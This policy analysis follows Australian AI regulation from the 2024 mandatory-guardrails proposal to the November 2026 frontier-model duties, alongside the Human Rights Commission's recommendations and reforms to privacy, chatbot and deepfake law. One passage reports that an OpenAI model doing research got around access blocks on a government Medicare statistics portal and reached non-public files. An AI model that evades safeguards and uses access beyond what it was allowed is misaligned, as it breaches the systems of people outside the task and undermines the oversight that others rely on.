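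The third option was an AI Act that Parliament could apply directly to the developer and its customers, enforced by an independent regulator, either a new body or an existing one with more powers. Setting this up would take time and money, and the Act could duplicate other laws. To limit duplication, the Department suggested letting a sector's own law take precedence wherever it met the same standard. It gave medical device software as a possible exclusion.

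This is close to the Act the Commission recommended in 2023, except that it would include a body to enforce it. The Department did not choose between the options, though it said the third would be the most consistent and provide full coverage.

When Husic launched the paper, Abbott (2024) wrote in *Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI* that the guardrails "could soon apply". The Department released the Voluntary AI Safety Standard at the same time so that businesses could adopt similar practices before any law required them.

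The proposals paper drew over 300 submissions, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Published responses*. In its *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024), the consumer group ACCAN supported option 3 and wanted a well-resourced, independent regulator. The industry association AIIA, in its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024), also supported clear, risk-based regulation, but wanted it flexible enough for the AI industry to innovate and grow.

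### The Commission's reply

The Australian Human Rights Commission responded on 4 October 2024 with eight recommendations. It welcomed the use of human rights as a key factor in deciding what counts as high-risk and called the guardrails "promising". It also supported option 3, the AI Act.

The Commission wanted the definition of high risk to combine the Department's principles with a non-exhaustive list of uses. The only use it proposed listing was AI for decisions about hiring, promotion and dismissal. The Department had already called one kind of hiring software high-risk, so the list might not have added much coverage of hiring, but it would have added certainty, because employers could no longer have argued that their hiring software fell outside the principles.

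The Commission also asked for a category of prohibited uses, with three examples:

- **Facial recognition.** It repeated its call for a moratorium until Parliament passed specific legislation. This fits awkwardly in a list of prohibited uses, since the Commission still supported a Model Law that would permit some of them.
- **Deepfake sexual material.** Parliament had recently passed a criminal law on this, and the Commission wanted AI regulation to reflect it.
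- **Social scoring.** Governments or companies would not be allowed to rate people by collecting data on their personal, financial and political conduct.

The Commission mainly criticised the guardrails for not expressly requiring high-risk AI to comply with human rights obligations. This criticism was accurate, although guardrail 2 referred organisations back to principles that included human rights. The Commission wanted guardrail 2 to mention human rights directly, and wanted developers and deployers to justify any limits their products placed on those rights. It also asked for the information people received under guardrail 7 to be understandable and accessible.

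The Commission renewed its call for an independent statutory AI Commissioner. It argued that businesses, agencies and the public were adopting AI quickly, often without understanding the risks, so someone had to educate them and help existing regulators adapt, in addition to monitoring and enforcement.

It is unclear whether the Commission now wanted one new body or two. It wrote that an AI Commissioner could have an "expansive role" that included enforcement, but it formally recommended the office it had proposed in 2021, which was not meant to be a regulator.

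The Commission also asked for clear timelines and complained that reform was not keeping up with the technology. It did not want urgent changes to wait for an AI Act, and cited the new deepfake law as an example of what Parliament could do in the meantime.

### The National AI Plan

The government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025, under a new industry minister, Tim Ayres. The plan's chapter on regulation, *Keep Australians safe*, does not mention the ten guardrails. In it, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks and that each regulator would remain responsible for its own field.

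According to the law firm MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, there would be no standalone AI Act and the government would not make the proposed guardrails mandatory. *Australia now has a National AI Plan*, from the law firm Piper Alderman, describes the government as having "officially abandoned" them.

The Department argued that Australia already had strong laws, most of which applied whatever technology a business used. It said that relying on these laws was flexible and made use of regulators' expertise, and that the government could still pass laws against particular harms. The government was considering further restrictions on "nudify" apps, for instance, which create fake nude images of people. A new AI Safety Institute would advise regulators, who would report any gaps in the law to it.

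The Department's best evidence was a Treasury review, which found that consumers have the same strong protections for AI products as for traditional ones and that the law needed only minor clarification. This finding is a good reason not to write a separate consumer law for AI, but it is weak evidence that a rejected job applicant or someone wrongly issued a welfare debt has enough protection. Reviews of AI in health care and copyright were still under way.

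Investment was another consideration. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) promises "clear and stable conditions" for investors. Australia attracted $10 billion of data centre investment in 2024, more than any country except the United States, and between 2023 and 2025 companies announced plans that could grow to more than $100 billion. The government was openly considering mandatory guardrails for much of that time, so these figures are not evidence that the prospect of them was deterring investors. The figures also provide little evidence about investment in AI developers, who would have had more of the duties.

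*Australia's AI Future* (NewKerala, 2025) connected the lack of strict new laws to a report warning that regulation could cost the economy billions. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had recommended pausing work on the guardrails until the government finished reviewing the gaps in existing law. The government went further than this advice, since a pause would have kept the proposal under consideration.

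Some academics liked the new approach. In IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School welcomed the focus on finding gaps in regulation first, because AI's applications are so complex and diverse. The Commission had made a similar argument in 2021 against regulating AI as a technology. An expert quoted by Scimex, a science news site, also found the "light-touch" stance encouraging but called for faster and more decisive action.

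A critic quoted by IDM compared the plan to regulating drones with road rules, where some rules apply but most of the risks "fly straight past". The critic was particularly concerned about AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as generating text. Existing law may still apply when an agent causes damage, but that does not guarantee anyone tested the agent before releasing it.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had itself made the more detailed case against relying on existing laws 15 months earlier. It had warned that many of them did not cover developers, that they focused on harm after it occurred, and that leaving each sector to respond separately was already producing gaps and inconsistent protection. In the plan's chapter on regulation, it did not answer those points or explain why it had changed its mind. It promised that the government would "not hesitate to intervene"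 if more regulation proved necessary, but set no test for deciding when that would be.

The government kept to this position into 2026. Its reply to a parliamentary inquiry, *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026), repeated the plan's sentence about established laws almost word for word.

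## The 2026 plan for an AI regulator and the fate of the other recommendations

The AI Safety Institute is now Australia's closest equivalent to the AI Safety Commissioner the Commission proposed. The government announced the Institute shortly before the National AI Plan, funded it with A$29.9 million and placed it inside the Department. The government cancelled the other body it had considered, a permanent expert advisory body that many people had asked for in 2023.

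### The AI Safety Institute

The Institute has some version of every function the Commission wanted for the AI Safety Commissioner except issuing guidance. According to the Minister for Industry and Innovation's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, the Institute would work directly with regulators, evaluate new AI capabilities and advise where legislation might need updating. It would also publish research for industry and the public, but this is not quite guidance in the Commission's sense. A study of a model's capabilities, for example, wouldn't show an employer how to use hiring software without breaking the Sex Discrimination Act.

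The announcement also promised the Institute the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law", which sounds like a power of enforcement. In the National AI Plan, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources described a weaker role, in which the Institute would give independent advice to existing regulators and those regulators would enforce the law.

Much of the Institute's early work concerns frontier models. The Attorney-General's Department's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, a joint statement by six ministers in July 2026, lists safety tests of frontier systems and research with CSIRO on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It also includes a project with the Gradient Institute on the risks of several AI agents interacting. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *AI safety science* also lists agreements with frontier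 labs and international tests of AI agents for problems such as data leaks and fraud.

This is useful work, but it does little for someone who is wrongly told they owe a welfare debt. The ministers who announced the Institute did not mention human rights, which were central to the Commission's proposal. The Institute is still new, though. Fraser (2026) noted in July that the government had only recently appointed its general manager.

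The Institute fails the Commission's test of independence. The test would have allowed it to sit inside an existing body, but it sits inside a department whose minister is also trying to bring AI investment to Australia. Safety and innovation will often be "complementary goals", as the ministers called them in their July statement, but the Institute may sometimes have to tell ministers that a company they want to attract has released an unsafe model.

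### The change of policy in 2026

On 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that the government would legislate national standards for AI. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* rightly called this a significant change of policy, since the government had decided only seven months earlier to rely on existing laws.

The standards were mostly about data centres. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*, operators of large data centres would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid and use water efficiently. The government also promised that writers, artists and journalists would control whether companies could train AI on their work. These measures had little to do with the Commission's main concern, which was unfair decisions about individuals.

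The government set up an Office of AI on the same day to design the standards and coordinate the legislation. The office is part of the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, as the department's *Office of AI* explains, but works closely with the industry department. It is a policy team and has no role in supervising companies.

By then an OpenAI model had broken into a government website, but the government did not know. On 18 June, while researching public spending on medicines, the model got around blocks on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for data about Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached files that were not public. The government said the model obtained no personal details and that the data was aggregated and has since become public, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

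The direct harm was therefore small, but OpenAI did not tell the government until September. Even then it wrote to a general email inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The government ordered a rapid review.

Ministers learned of the breach about two months after the July announcement, so it can't explain that announcement. It had more influence on what followed. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* described the regulator and the new duties on developers as the government's response to the breach.

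A September consultation paper came between the two announcements. *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026) summarised its proposals as rules for data centres of 30 megawatts or more and safety conditions for frontier AI training, including incident reporting. The November plan appears broader because it would apply to frontier companies that operate in Australia, not only those that train models there. This matters because most frontier models come from overseas.

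### What the government announced in November

On 10 November 2026, Albanese announced six duties for frontier AI companies and a regulator to enforce them. As So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, and EconoTimes listed them, the companies would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and reduce serious risks from their models;
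- report incidents to the government quickly;
- allow independent evaluations of their models;
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks; and
- comply with updated standards as the technology changes.

The government has revived part of the ten guardrails it dropped in December 2025, but for far fewer companies. The guardrails would have covered banks, employers and anyone else who used AI in a high-risk setting, while the new duties would cover only the developers of the most advanced models. The plan is stricter for those developers in at least one way, because the Department had left open the possibility that they could assess their own systems under the guardrails.

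The regulator would monitor compliance and could impose what the government called "significant" penalties, although the government has not yet given amounts. It has promised further consultation before it provides more detail, and some of that detail will determine how well the duties work. For example, OpenAI took about three months to report the Medicare breach, so a duty to report "rapidly" needs a deadline. A deadline helps only if the company knows what its model has done, which is one reason to also require security controls and outside evaluation.

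Xinhua reported in *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) that the government released the rapid review on the same day and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. One recommendation was only to consider compulsory reporting of cyber incidents and of "misaligned" behaviour, where a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. Another was to examine changes to criminal law, possibly including an offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct. The government could accept both without creating a reporting rule or an offence, although the six duties, which are separate from the review, do include reporting.

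No regulator exists yet, although So wrote that the government had "established" one. Parliament would first have to pass a law. According to So, the six duties would go into the same legislation as the data centre standards. In July the government expected to legislate those standards in early 2027, but Information Age reported that the bill would be introduced to Parliament then, which would mean a later start. In November the government set no date for introducing the new duties, so early 2027 is best read as a target.

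### The regulator and the Commission's proposed office

| | AI Safety Commissioner, as the Commission proposed it | Regulator announced in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Help existing regulators, government and business use AI safely and lawfully | Enforce safety and security standards |
| Harms | Any harm from AI, with particular attention to human rights | Serious risks from frontier models, including cyber incidents |
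| Powers | Monitor, advise and publish guidance; perhaps audit systems occasionally | Monitor compliance and impose penalties |
| Independence | Independent structure, operations and legal mandate | Few details announced |

The regulator would be much more powerful than the office the Commission proposed but would deal with far fewer problems. Suppose a company builds CV-screening software on a frontier model, and the software unfairly rejects a woman's job application. The regulator would supervise the model's developer, but not the employer and probably not the company that sold the software. It might act if it considered the model's bias a serious risk, though the November announcement concentrated on security. The AI Safety Commissioner couldn't have fined the employer either, but could have helped the discrimination and privacy regulators understand the software.

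The new regulator would be far more useful than the AI Safety Commissioner in responding to the Medicare breach. The Commissioner could have studied the breach and advised ministers, but could not have penalised OpenAI for reporting it late.

The planned legislation resembles the AI Act in recommendation 22 in one respect, which is that it covers a risk existing law did not sufficiently address. A model that breaks into a government website while doing research is a reasonable example of such a risk, though the Commission did not discuss it in 2023. The government might answer that discrimination and privacy law already protect the job applicant, whereas no regulator was responsible for how companies train frontier models. That is a fair reason to start with frontier models, but it doesn't deal with the Department's own warning in 2024 that existing laws mostly apply after the harm has happened.

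Independence may matter more for the new regulator than for the office the Commission proposed, because the regulator would have to penalise companies whose investment the government wants. OpenAI, for example, is involved in building a very large data centre on the edge of Sydney. The regulator would also work with the AI Safety Institute on technical oversight, so some of its expertise would come from inside a government department.

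Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, welcomed the standards but, So reported, thought the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain by attracting the computing power used for training. Hosting training does give a country leverage, because it can inspect more of the process. But "only" seems too strong. Australia can also set conditions on companies that want to sell to Australians, and OpenAI said it would work with the government on drafting the legislation. The plan would be weakest against a developer with no business in Australia, whose agents could still reach an Australian website.

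### The status of the other recommendations

The Commission's other main proposals have moved separately, mostly through privacy and online safety law. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

| Proposal (2023 recommendations) | Status |
|---|---|
| Privacy Act reform (1–2) | Partly adopted in 2024; a further draft bill followed in August 2026 |
| Telling people about automated decisions (31, 36) | Partly adopted; disclosure in privacy policies starts on 10 December 2026 |
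| Reasons and appeals for government decisions (27–30) | Not adopted; ministers promised a wider framework in July 2026 |
| Facial recognition law and moratorium (40–42) | Not acted on; the privacy regulator updated its guidance for shops in August 2026 |
| Compulsory human rights impact assessments (43) | Not legislated as of December 2026 |
| Regulation of consumer chatbots (7–9) | Proposed; the government had released a draft duty of care bill by November 2026 |
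| Action on deepfakes (among 12–18) | Adopted for sexual material in 2024; a ban on "nudify" apps was in progress in July 2026 |

### Privacy

Parliament passed a first set of changes to the Privacy Act in late 2024. According to Ford's *Australia publishes initial proposals for second wave of Privacy Act reforms*, the changes gave the privacy regulator new enforcement powers and let individuals sue over serious invasions of privacy. The Commission had wanted that right to sue since its 2021 report.

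The government published a second set in draft on 31 August 2026. Its central proposal is a "fair and reasonable" test for collecting, using and disclosing personal information. Ford explained that a company would have to show that its handling of data was objectively fair, and could not rely on a customer's consent alone. This is close to what the Commission wanted in Recommendation 1. The Attorney-General's Department's *Modernising Australia’s privacy laws for the digital age* (2026) also promises to end "take-it-or-leave-it" conditions, which the Commission had criticised in almost the same words.

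The draft is not yet a bill before Parliament. Consultation closed on 18 September, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Reform* (2026) describes the text as still subject to government consideration.

### Automated decisions

From 10 December 2026, an organisation covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in its privacy policy that it uses software to make important decisions about people. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* sets out three conditions, all of which must apply:

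- the organisation has arranged for a computer program to make the decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it;
- the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests; and
- the program uses personal information about that person.

The policy must then list the kinds of personal information such programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds they contribute to substantially.

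The Commission's recommendations on notice mention only AI, but the rule also covers ordinary rule-based software and even spreadsheets with automated formulas, according to the privacy regulator's guidance. The law lists decisions about statutory benefits as an example of significant decisions. A scheme like Robodebt would probably qualify. An organisation cannot avoid the rule just by having a manager approve whatever the software recommends.

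The rule does much less for the person affected, however. Recommendation 36 would have required the employer to tell the woman rejected by hiring software that AI was materially used in the decision. Under the new rule, she has to find the employer's privacy policy, where she might read that the company uses applicants' qualifications and employment history to shortlist them. The policy does not have to reveal how the algorithm works, and she won't learn what the software concluded about her or why. The law also gives her no general right to ask a human to review the decision.

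It could still help her a little. An applicant who suspects discrimination could at least find out that software ranks candidates, and a regulator or journalist could compare many employers' policies. But the Privacy Act has an exemption for small businesses, and Sparke Helmore's *A new era for privacy in Australia* notes that the 2026 draft bill would neither remove nor update it. A small estate agency that screens tenants with software might therefore not have to disclose anything.

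People affected by government decisions may eventually get more protection. In their July 2026 statement, the ministers listed a framework, led by the Attorney-General, to regulate automated decision-making in federal agencies. They wanted decisions to be fair, accurate and transparent, but did not say whether people would get reasons, a technical explanation or an appeal to a tribunal. Progress has been slow, as the framework was already under development in September 2024.

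### Facial recognition and impact assessments

The ministers' July 2026 priorities included neither a facial recognition law nor a moratorium, so businesses have to work out what general privacy law allows. The regulator investigated Bunnings and Kmart under the same law.

In August 2026, the privacy regulator updated its guidance on facial recognition in shops. Dino (2026), in *Privacy commissioner updates guidance on facial recognition technology in retail spaces*, reported that the guidance covers consent, exceptions in the legislation and how businesses should govern the technology. Such guidance can clarify existing rules, but it can't create the specific rules that the Commission wanted Parliament to write, and it leaves shops free to scan faces where an exception applies. It also doesn't cover police use, which was one of the Commission's main reasons for wanting a moratorium.

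The Commission's proposal for impact assessments has made no more progress in Parliament. The nearest recent proposal was to require privacy impact assessments for projects with high privacy risks. The government agreed to this after its earlier review of the Privacy Act, but Sparke Helmore lists it among the measures missing from the 2026 draft bill. It would also have been narrower than recommendation 43. For example, a privacy assessment of Robodebt might have covered how the agency used tax data but not whether the debts were lawful.

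The November plan would make frontier developers assess the risks of their models, according to White. This requirement would not make a government agency check a particular system before using it to cut someone's benefits.

### Chatbots and deepfakes

For chatbots, the government's main proposal is a digital duty of care. Under the ministers' July plan, AI companies would have to build in safety from the start and deal with potential harm before it happened. Such a duty could apply to cases like Snapchat's My AI. The Commission had asked for more specific requirements, including prolonged testing, and under a general duty companies could more easily dispute how much testing is enough. Neely noted in November that the government had released a draft bill.

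Deepfakes are the one area where Parliament clearly did more than the Commission asked for in 2023. It made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. The offence does not cover political deception, so it would not apply to the Commission's most alarming example, a deepfake that distorts decisions during a military crisis.
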